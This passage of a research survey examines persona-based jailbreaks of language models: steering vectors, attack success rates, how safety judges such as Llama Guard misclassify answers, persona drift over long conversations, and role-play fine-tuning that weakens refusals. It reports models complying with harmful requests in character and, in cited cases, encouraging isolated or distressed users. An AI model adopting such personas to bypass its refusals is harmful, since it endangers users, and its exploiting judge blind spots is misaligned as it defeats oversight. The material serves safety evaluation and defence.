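A persona set by a prompt is also harder to remove than an injected vector. On Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the role-play direction lowered ASR only from 81.5% to 79.5%, whereas removing the compliance vector had restored nearly all of Llama's refusals. This is probably because the role-play prompt stays in the context and can bring the persona back with each new token. Amplifying refusal instead made 169 of 200 answers open with a disclaimer, but some then returned to the role and complied. Zhong and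 Li's removal test therefore doesn't show that one late-layer edit would stop a persona set by a prompt.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a design better suited to written personas. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and presents each request with and without the role-play text. Internal changes that appear with both requests come from the role-play format, so a change that appears only with the harmful one is a better candidate for the cause of the lost refusal. Researchers can then test that candidate by intervening on it.

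### Choosing which vectors to test first

Once a developer has the vectors, computing a cosine takes almost no work, while a behavioural test needs hundreds of answers and a judge. An evaluator can therefore reasonably use cosines to choose which traits to test. On Llama, an evaluator with time to test only three of the five traits at their high ends could have found the three most dangerous by ranking them by opposition to refusal.

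A strongly negative cosine with refusal is a reason to test a vector early, but vectors with a cosine near zero or above still need testing. Extraversion was almost at right angles to refusal and still reached 48.0%, and the low end of conscientiousness, which points toward refusal, reached 29.5%. For personas set by a prompt, the Mistral result suggests that even the sign of the cosine may be misleading.

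Researchers would have to fix a prediction rule on some models and vectors and show that it predicts ASR on others before internal measurements could replace behavioural tests. Existing results suggest this is far off, since the same signs went with high ASRs on Llama and low ones on Qwen3.5-9B.

Changing a model's internals may be more useful for repairing a failure that a behavioural test has already found. Bosco and Srinivasan reduced the role-play attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5% by amplifying refusal while suppressing the persona direction. The same repair failed in different ways on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which they found by testing the models' answers.

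## The same answers scored by different judges

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge that labels the answers. Zhong and Li ran several judges on the same answers, and the results show how far judges can disagree. The table compares two of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the first with the compliant persona alone and the second with the refusal direction also added at an earlier layer.

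| Measure | Compliant persona | Compliant persona and early refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a refusal phrase | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Answers Llama Guard labels unsafe | 41.9% | 98.1% |
| Mean StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| Mean GPT-4o leakage score (0 to 3) | 0.61 | 0.01 |

In the second test, Llama Guard labelled nearly every answer unsafe, while the other two judges found almost nothing harmful. Zhong and Li's main results list the StrongREJECT scores as 7.0% and 0.8%. These are average scores, whereas Llama Guard's percentages are shares of answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. An average of 0.07 means at most 14% of answers scored above 0.5, and for the second test the limit is about 2%. Even at those limits, the judges disagree widely.

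### What each judge measures

Llama Guard classifies the request and the answer together, but its label doesn't measure how much the answer would help someone do harm. The classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark gives higher scores to more harmful content. The leakage judge is GPT-4o with a written scale: 0 for no relevant harmful information, 1 for generic background, 2 for at least one significant practical detail, and 3 for several that would materially help.

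The leakage scores allow a rough check on Llama Guard. In the second test, they averaged 0.01 over 313 answers, which means a total of at most four points, so at least 309 answers scored zero. GPT-4o therefore found nothing harmful and relevant in at least 303 of the 307 answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. In the first test, at most 31% of answers can have scored 2 or more, so at least one answer in ten was unsafe according to Llama Guard but contained no significant practical detail according to GPT-4o.

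Llama Guard may be right to flag some of these answers, since a hateful answer can be harmful without practical detail. But it can greatly overcount dangerous help, because an answer that repeats the terms of a harmful request without refusing may look like compliance even if it makes no sense.

The other two judges can underestimate harm. Zhong and Li stopped every answer after 150 tokens, roughly 100 words, so an answer that began with background may have ended before it reached anything useful. A low score would then reflect the token limit rather than the model's safety.

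On Qwen2.5-7B, the average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.207 under the compliant persona to 0.054 when Zhong and Li also removed a random direction, which should have little effect. The other judges' results barely changed, with Llama Guard going from 33.5% to 35.1% and leakage from 0.99 to 0.93. Either the StrongREJECT judge is unstable on these answers or one of the published figures is wrong.

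### Refusal, compliance and "degenerate" answers

Zhong and Li combine their judges into three labels, applied in a fixed order:

1. An answer is a refusal if one of a list of phrases appears in its first 500 characters.
2. Otherwise it is a "bypass", meaning harmful compliance, if StrongREJECT scores it above 0.5 or Llama Guard labels it unsafe.
3. Anything left over is "degenerate".

In the first test, 42.2% of answers were bypasses and 56.2% were degenerate, so harmful answers didn't rise as much as refusals fell. But Llama Guard accounts for at least 126 of the 132 bypasses, so its errors carry over into the bypass label. In the second test, 95.8% of answers counted as bypasses.

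The order also matters, because an answer that apologises and then helps counts as a refusal. When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction at two late layers, 65.5% of Llama's answers counted as refusals and Llama Guard labelled 53.7% unsafe. Only 24.6% were bypasses, so at least 29% of all answers must have been both refusals and unsafe. Either the model refused and then complied, or Llama Guard mislabelled its refusals. The phrase list can also misclassify answers on its own, since it includes "decline", which would match a sentence about a decline in profits.

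"Degenerate" is the least informative label because it only covers answers that fit no other label, and no judge measured coherence on the harmful requests. A clearer scheme would score each answer separately on whether it declines the request, whether it makes sense, and whether it contains information that would help someone do harm. These scores would distinguish a refusal followed by instructions from a refusal alone, and gibberish from a harmless but sensible reply.

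### How the 25-personality study checked its judge

Li and colleagues checked Llama Guard, their main judge, in two ways. First, three people labelled 100 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, balanced between system prompts and steering and between answers that Llama Guard had called safe and unsafe. The three people's agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

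κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people label half the answers unsafe, any two of them would agree on 50% of the answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86%.

Li and colleagues conclude that this validates Llama Guard, but the figure only measures how well the people agreed with one another. Three people could agree perfectly and still contradict Llama Guard. The paper doesn't report how often the people agreed with Llama Guard, although this could be calculated from the same 100 labels.

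The second check compared Llama Guard with two other safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and GPT-Safeguard, on 1,500 answers. Kappa for all three was 0.665. Pairwise kappa was 0.607 between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, 0.715 between Llama Guard and GPT-Safeguard, and 0.682 between the other two. Llama Guard matched the majority on 90.5% of answers, but its own vote counted toward that majority, so it differed only when both other classifiers disagreed with it, which happened on about 142 answers. The classifiers may also share errors, which can't be detected by measuring their agreement.

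Neither check reports agreement for each persona or route. The human sample had about four answers per persona if it was spread evenly, and included no answers from example dialogues or from the other three chat models. The judge could therefore be nearly always wrong on one persona even with an average kappa of 0.7.

Other results in the study suggest that the errors do vary. Refusals made up 38% of the answers about violence that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the highest share for any domain. Llama Guard also labelled as unsafe every answer that the Dark Triad composite gave under steering to requests about code or cybersecurity, but the study's example of such an answer is incoherent and contains no code.

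### How judges err on role-based text

*Who Judges the Judges?* reports judges' error rates on text that includes roles. Four large models answered risky Chinese requests that the researchers had rewritten in 21 ways, ten of which used roles or competing instructions. Seven safety classifiers then judged the 35,508 answers. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe answers that a judge labels unsafe, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe.

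| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Most judges detected more of the unsafe answers under three well-known role templates. But PolyGuard also labelled between 98.7% and almost 100% of the safe answers under those templates unsafe, so its high recall there means little. When the request hid a harmful phrase in the first letters of several lines, no judge detected much more than a quarter of the unsafe answers. A judge's error rate on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another.

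The results also depend on how uncertain verdicts are counted. Qwen3Guard can return a third verdict, "disputed", which the table counts as safe. Counting it as unsafe would raise recall to 60.2% and the false-positive rate to 14.9%.

These figures are limited evidence about personas. The roles came from jailbreak templates rather than personality descriptions, and the labels treated as correct came mostly from other language models. Three models labelled every answer, a fourth settled disagreements, and human experts checked between 20% and 80% of the answers, depending on how much the models had disagreed. The classifier may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

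A change of style alone can also affect judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o-mini's answers on six criteria, including safety, refusal and helpfulness. They translated the answers into five languages. They also made ten rewrites of each answer that gave advice in a regulated field, such as a more formal or more conversational version. Across the rewritten answers, the judges' safety verdicts matched very often, but agreement was much lower after correction for chance.

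Percentage agreement was much higher than chance-corrected agreement because nearly all the verdicts were the same. Two judges who each label a random 99% of answers safe will agree about 98% of the time by chance. In the translation test, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts on 98.7% of the advice answers, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The same problem occurs with a persona that rarely produces unsafe answers, so high percentage agreement on its answers is weak evidence that the verdicts are reliable.

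### Judges that keep to one definition of safety

A developer may need a different definition of safety for each persona. A villain in a game for adults can threaten other characters, but a tutor for nine-year-olds probably shouldn't discuss sex. Developers usually write the definition into the judge's prompt.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges follow such a definition. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including neutral information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to fit the new definitions, but they changed about 5%. Removing the definition made almost no difference to their accuracy under the standard policy,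 which suggests that they had relied mainly on their training.

The judges could follow unfamiliar rules when safety wasn't involved, and most made no mistakes when the rules defined only ball sports as unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the new safety definitions but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. So they seem to have understood the definitions but applied them less when the task was about safety. The experiments mostly used judgments of users' requests, although the team reports a similar pattern for models' answers.

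Judges do respond to some policy changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four judges records of AI agents' actions along with a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. This seems to conflict with Alloula and colleagues' result, but they changed which subjects counted as unsafe, while Weng and colleagues made the whole policy more lenient and chose many ambiguous cases. A judge may be able to adjust how strict it is but not which subjects it treats as unsafe.

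Weng and colleagues also found that rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of the judges' verdicts, beyond the variation from running the same prompt again. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts came from such rewordings on cases that human annotators found clear. A difference of a few percentage points between two personas may therefore mean nothing if the evaluator worded the judge's instructions differently for each.

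### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true rate of unsafe answers. The judge's unsafe labels consist of the unsafe answers it catches and the safe answers it mislabels:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

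Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge labels 17% of a persona's answers unsafe, about the average for system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The last row below uses Llama Guard 4's error rates on the Chinese answers, and the other rows use hypothetical error rates.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
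| 90% | 5% | 14.1% |
| 90% | 15% | 2.7% |
| 43.1% | 8.1% | 25.4% |

If the persona's style raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, the estimate falls from about 14% to under 3%. Two personas with the same observed ASR could therefore differ fivefold in how often they do harm. The last row shows that the error can also go the other way. A judge that misses more than half of the unsafe answers makes a persona look safer than it is. (Those rates come from another language and a later version of Llama Guard, so they don't correct the Llama result.)

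A judge's false-positive rate can rise even if the persona's style doesn't confuse it. For example, a judge might mislabel 1% of refusals and 30% of other safe answers as unsafe. If 95% of the safe answers from a model without a persona are refusals, the false-positive rate is about 2.5%. If a persona makes the model more talkative, so that only half of its safe answers are refusals, the rate rises to 15.5%. Evaluators therefore can't safely reuse the baseline's error rates for the persona.

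In the largest result of the 25-personality study, Llama Guard labelled 81.8% of the answers from the steered conscientious and agreeable persona unsafe. By the same formula, if the true rate were only 10%, the classifier must have mislabelled about 80% of the safe answers, even if it caught every unsafe one. Such a high error rate seems possible only because the same classifier disagreed with GPT-4o about nearly every answer in Zhong and Li's second test.

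The persona's unsafe answers were coherent, so an error on that scale is unlikely, but a coherent answer can still be unhelpful. In the plagiarism example from Li and colleagues, the model's first strategy is to understand the importance of plagiarism. There is strong evidence that this persona stopped refusing, but weaker evidence that four in five of its answers would have helped someone do harm.

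### The human labels this requires

To use the correction, an evaluator needs human labels for a sample of answers from each combination of persona and route, and from the baseline. The sample has to include answers the judge classified as safe, because only those can show which unsafe answers it missed. Labelling only the answers it classified as unsafe would show how many were false alarms but not the judge's recall.

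Unsafe answers are often rare, so it makes sense to draw equal numbers from the answers the judge labels unsafe and those it labels safe, as Li and colleagues did. The evaluator must then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the judge labels 17% of answers unsafe, and people check 100 from each group and find that 75 of the "unsafe" answers and 2 of the "safe" ones are really unsafe.

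| Quantity | Unweighted sample | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| True rate of unsafe answers | 38.5% | 14.4% |

The weighted true rate is 0.17 × 0.75 + 0.83 × 0.02, or 14.4%. An evaluator who ignored the weights would get 38.5%, because the sample contains a far larger share of "unsafe" answers than the persona normally produces.

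Human labelers need a written definition of harm that suits the product, and they should label answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the persona's name. At least two should label each answer independently, with a way to settle disagreements. Some answers need an expert, since a layperson can't always tell whether medical advice is dangerous or whether attack code would work. A kappa of 0.71 among three people suggests that even careful human labels contain errors, which will carry over into the corrected rate.

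## Personas in long conversations

Most of the tests described so far put a single request to the model right after giving it a persona. A real user may talk to the same persona for an hour, and the model may behave differently by the end. Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its assigned or default persona during a conversation. Two detailed studies seem to have conflicting results on how drift affects safety. In one, models playing fictional characters refused more harmful requests as the conversation went on. In the other, models with no assigned character drifted from their usual assistant role, and some encouraged simulated users to cut themselves off from other people.

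### Safety questions at ten points in a conversation

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters to seven models. The characters included the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters.

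Each character held conversations of 102 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, work and opinions. In goal-oriented conversations, the user asked for everyday help, such as with a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. These requests were messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The team ran each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time.

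The team then cut every conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from round 0 (no conversation yet) to round 102. At each point they gave the model the 450 XSTest prompts, 250 harmless and 200 harmful. Each prompt followed its own copy of the conversation, so the other prompts were never in the model's context. This design generates the conversation once and reuses it, whereas a separate 102-round conversation for each prompt would have taken about 46,000 replies per persona. The drawback is that anything odd about that conversation affects all 450 answers.

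| Comparison | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Personas at round 0, against no persona | Fewer | More |
| Personas later in interviews, against round 0 | More | More |
| Personas later in everyday tasks, against round 0 | More | Fewer |

After 11 rounds, and at every later point tested, the models with personas refused harmful requests significantly more often than at round 0. Their refusal rates approached those of the same models without a persona. False refusals increased only in the interviews.

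The paper shows refusal rates only in charts, so the direction of each change is clearer than its amount. A regression gives some idea of the amounts, using three classes of model size: the smaller model of each family, the larger one, and Gemini. With each step up in size, the change in harmful-request refusals between the first and last rounds shrank by 8.75, apparently in percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.93 to 13.57). Two steps make 17.5 points, so if Gemini's refusals rose at all, the smallest models' refusals must have risen by more than about 17 points. Model size had no significant effect on the change in false refusals (−2.73, interval −7.54 to 2.08).

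These figures measure how often the models refused, not how harmful their answers were. The judge, another language model, looked only for an explicit statement that the model would not or could not answer, so it counted mockery and evasion in character as answers. It agreed with a person on 49 of 50 sampled replies. When a user asked Gemma-3-4B, playing Michael Scott, how to snipe a local politician, the character misread "snipe" and talked about exposing the politician's failings. The early shortfall in refusals therefore probably overstates how much dangerous help these characters gave.

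Luz de Araujo and colleagues explain the change as a return to default behaviour. Over the conversation, the characters' scores on a Big Five questionnaire moved toward those of the model without a persona. Phrases typical of the character became rarer, and phrases such as "As an AI" became more common. The number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the model without a persona fell by 41%. The conversations fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had the system prompt.

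A return to default can't explain the false refusals in the interviews, though. Personas already refused more harmless requests than the baseline at round 0, so as they faded they should have refused fewer. Some of the late refusals sound like a model that has dropped its character. At round 0, Gemma-3-27B, as the witch Mary Sibley, advised on staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds, it replied that it "cannot and will not" provide such information, even for a fictional show. Other refusals are in character. Gemini, as the teenager Juno MacGuff, wouldn't give Minnie Mouse's address and complained that she was nobody's personal assistant. Perhaps a hundred friendly interview questions also make a sudden change of subject look suspicious, but the study did not test this.

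### How far a model is from its default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift from the inside, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role to a common list of questions. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model fully took on the role, which gave one vector per role. Then they subtracted:

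Assistant Axis = (average over default replies) − (average over role vectors)

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis measures how closely the model resembles its default self. As a check, the team looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. It was similar to the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles lie near the other.

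To track drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The three tested models had no system prompt. With every simulated user, each tested model stayed close to its default persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned the AI about its own nature.

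The latest message seems to affect a model's persona more than the length of the conversation does. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near the default. Personal confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it. An evaluator might therefore reproduce some drift with one well-chosen message, although a user is unlikely to confide in a model without some conversation first.

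### Does drift cause harm?

In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave the model one of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and followed it with a harmful request. The first reply's position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers to the request (r between 0.39 and 0.52). When the first reply was near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. Farther from that end, the rate also depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

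This experiment moved the models by assigning roles, so it doesn't directly show that gradual drift makes a model harmful. The evidence for that comes from individual conversations. In one, a user's family was worried about the user's beliefs, and Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, it promised an isolated user it would always be with them. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. None of these users asked for dangerous instructions, so a test built from harmful requests would have missed all three failures.

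*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) is evidence that leaving the default persona is not always dangerous. In the study, copies of the same model talked to each other for 60 messages and then took safety tests. The models gave more safe responses after these dialogues than before. The safest responses followed conversations that had ended in what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss", an exchange of thanks and abstract spiritual language. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model far from its default often produced a mystical style, so the two states may be related, though nobody has compared them on the axis.

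### Limiting drift, and what it costs

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, but capping acts only when the model has moved too far from its default:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 3 and an activation projects to 5, nothing changes. If it projects to 1, the formula adds 2 along the axis to raise the projection to 3.

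The team tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts. Without intervention, such prompts had drawn harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly 26% to 35% if applied to those rates. When the team replayed the worrying conversations with capping, Qwen suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the user's distress.

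The best settings didn't reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the team chose those settings by their results on the same jailbreaks and tests, so new jailbreaks and tests might show a smaller benefit or a larger drop in performance. The tests also didn't measure how well a capped model plays a character. A method that holds the model near its default assistant could weaken the persona that a game or companion service sells.

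### Why refusals return in one case and weaken in the other

The two studies start their models at different distances from the default assistant. A model assigned a villain persona starts far from the default, so its refusals return as it moves back, whereas a model without a persona starts at the default and can only move away. Lu and colleagues show the first process in a conversation where they told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. It began by giving unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection on the axis rose to the normal assistant range, and it then refused half the time when asked for help with a fake passport.

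A first-turn test would therefore overstate the broker's danger to someone who has been discussing investments with it for a while. The same test would show the default assistant refusing almost everything, but would miss how it behaves with a distressed user fifteen turns later. For false refusals, the direction of the error depends on the conversation. Testing the fictional characters at round 0 would have understated false refusals during an interview and overstated them during everyday tasks.

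Fading makes the model safer only if the persona had made it less safe. A tutor for young children may have a system prompt that rules out subjects the underlying model would discuss. If that persona fades, its extra caution may fade too. Neither study tested such a persona.

The axis doesn't explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues found more refusals of harmful requests after long interviews than after everyday tasks. Questions about a character's background moved Qwen's broker away from the assistant, so interviews should maintain the character and keep refusals low. The characters' replies in the interviews stayed convincing until the last rounds, but refusals had risen by round 11. A model may stay in character while the subject suits the character and drop it when a harmful request changes the subject. If so, how convincing a persona sounds is a poor predictor of what the model will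 refuse.

### Safety turn by turn under pressure

In both studies the conversation before the harmful request was mostly harmless. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, instead had a simulated user pursue one harmful goal throughout. They tested three models, none with an assigned persona, on two goals, one about medical treatment that needs a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply, and the table shows the share labelled safe.

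| Model and goal | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The first-reply figures are based on little data. For the shorter conversations, the team built branching trees in which the model and the user each wrote two versions of every message. Each tree has only two first replies, so ten trees give 20. A rate of "100%" therefore means 20 safe replies out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. The later falls are far too large to be due to the small sample. However, the study used only two goals and one classifier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about other requests.

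Salmani and Lewis found that the user's messages became safer over time, according to Llama Guard, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. They suggest that the model's earlier concessions remain in the conversation and make further ones more likely. That would also explain the contrast with *Persistent Personas?*, where the earlier conversation contained no such concessions. But the simulated user is also a model, playing a hostile character. Its messages may have become milder because that persona was fading, or because it had started asking indirectly, which a classifier could mistake for safety.

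A rate for each turn also doesn't show how many users receive an unsafe answer. Suppose that 90% of replies are safe at each of six turns. If the failures are independent, only 53% of conversations (0.9⁶) contain no unsafe reply. If the same tenth of conversations fail at every turn, 90% contain none. An evaluator therefore needs two figures:

safe rate at turn t = safe replies at turn t ÷ conversations that reach turn t

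clean rate at turn t = conversations with no unsafe reply up to turn t ÷ conversations that reach turn t

For Gemma and the medical goal, at most 15% of conversations could have remained free of unsafe replies through the 51st reply, because 85% of the 51st replies were unsafe. The turns worth testing depend on the product. Conversations of over 100 rounds are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so for most services the first ten or twenty rounds matter more than the hundredth.

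### Reminding a model of its persona

Developers can counter drift by repeating the persona during the conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, 14 of them written by the persona. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), talking to a friend about school. Four language models rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54.

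| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions about the faded behaviours, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

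The last column covers the period after the first reminders could take effect. Every method slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Intervening only after drift appeared had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. With fixed reminders, the ratings held roughly steady in the intervals that contained one and fell by about five points in those that didn't, so the effect wore off quickly. The 87% probably overstates the last method's success, because the method used the ratings on each symptom to write its instructions and was then measured on the same scale.

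Leins and colleagues measured how well the persona lasted, not whether the model was safe. If a persona makes the model refuse less often, a reminder that preserves the persona may also keep the refusal rate from recovering. If the persona is cautious, the same reminder could preserve its caution. Evaluators should therefore test long conversations with the product's reminders switched on, since a test without them could show a recovery in refusals that the product's users would never see.

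### The limits of simulated users

Long tests need thousands of user messages, so researchers usually have a language model write them, but the simulated user may not stay in character. The ADHD study simulated a student of the kind an evaluator might use to test a tutor, and without reminders most of the student's symptoms had disappeared after 28 messages. A simulated user who starts out distressed may likewise become calm, and the tested model would then look safer late in the conversation only because its user had become easier to deal with.

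Safety training can also interfere with the simulated user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to play high-risk users, partly because it stayed in character with few refusals or safety warnings. That makes the conversations possible, but it doesn't show that the model writes the way a suicidal person would.

The simulator can change the model under test as well. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. Each model settled into a characteristic style when it debated a copy of itself. In mixed pairs, some models pulled their partners toward their own style much more than others did. For example, Claude Haiku had a strong influence, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Drift in a safety test could therefore come partly from the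 choice of simulator. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three simulators, whereas Salmani and Lewis always paired a model with itself.

Comparisons of simulated users with real people have found large differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on a benchmark of AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed too little frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users exposed different failures than real users did, and were least accurate when standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

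Both comparisons measured task success, so they don't show how simulating users affects safety results. Cooperative simulators would probably understate the risk from angry or distressed users, while a simulator told to pursue a harmful goal for 50 messages is more persistent than most people. Evaluators can't ethically ask vulnerable people to test a model that might encourage self-harm. They can check a simulator against real conversations that users have agreed to share, and use human testers for less dangerous conversations.

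## Personas trained into the weights

A persona set by a system prompt can fade during a long conversation. A developer who wants it to last can train it into the model's weights, and the model then needs no instruction to play the part. Deleting the system prompt no longer removes the persona, so an evaluator needs a copy of the model from before the training as a baseline.

### One model for each of 95 characters

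Role-play fine-tuning is the clearest example of training a persona into a model's weights. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a public collection of role-play data. The original model refused 98.5% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a safety benchmark, while the 95 fine-tuned models refused 74.8% on average.

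The loss of safety varied by character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models trained as more villainous characters lose more safety.

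Villainy can't be the only cause, because the Hawking model's refusal rate also fell about ten points below the original's. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken refusals. An evaluator could measure this effect by training the same model on ordinary dialogue of the same length. The refusal rates also don't measure how much harm the answers would do.

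The team then developed a remedy and tested it with ten characters on three models. For each training reply, they compared its probability under two prompts, one describing the character and one that also told the model to be unsafe. Replies that were more probable under the unsafe prompt went into a "harmful" subset. Training then minimized the sum of two losses:

L = L_role + λ · L_KL

The first loss, L_role, falls as the model learns the character's replies. The second, L_KL, rises as the model's predictions on the harmful subset move away from those of the original model, and λ sets its weight. The harmful subset held about 40% of the replies for Krueger, a villain, and 20% for Hawking, so the constraint covered more of Krueger's data.

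| Refusal rate | Original | Role-play training | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, jailbreaks | 78.8% | 46.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | 45.6% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks | 30.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

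The constraint recovered much of the lost safety and left the role-play scores about the same. For Llama, most of the recovery on plain harmful requests did not depend on which replies the team chose. A random subset of the same size raised the refusal rate to 82.9%, about 70% of the full improvement. On jailbreaks, the random subset made almost no difference (46.4%), so the choice of replies mattered there.

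Role-play training alone made Qwen and Gemma refuse jailbreaks slightly more often. Zhao and colleagues think this is because some of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher or in code, which the trained models had become worse at reading. If they are right, the increase does not mean the models became more cautious.

### Persona vectors and when to apply them

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated its extraction in *Persona Vectors*, and *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version of their procedure. In that version, the model answers each question in a set twice, once under a system prompt that asks for the trait and once under a neutral prompt. A judge scores both answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep the pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50. The vector is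 the average difference in activations between the two sets of answers.

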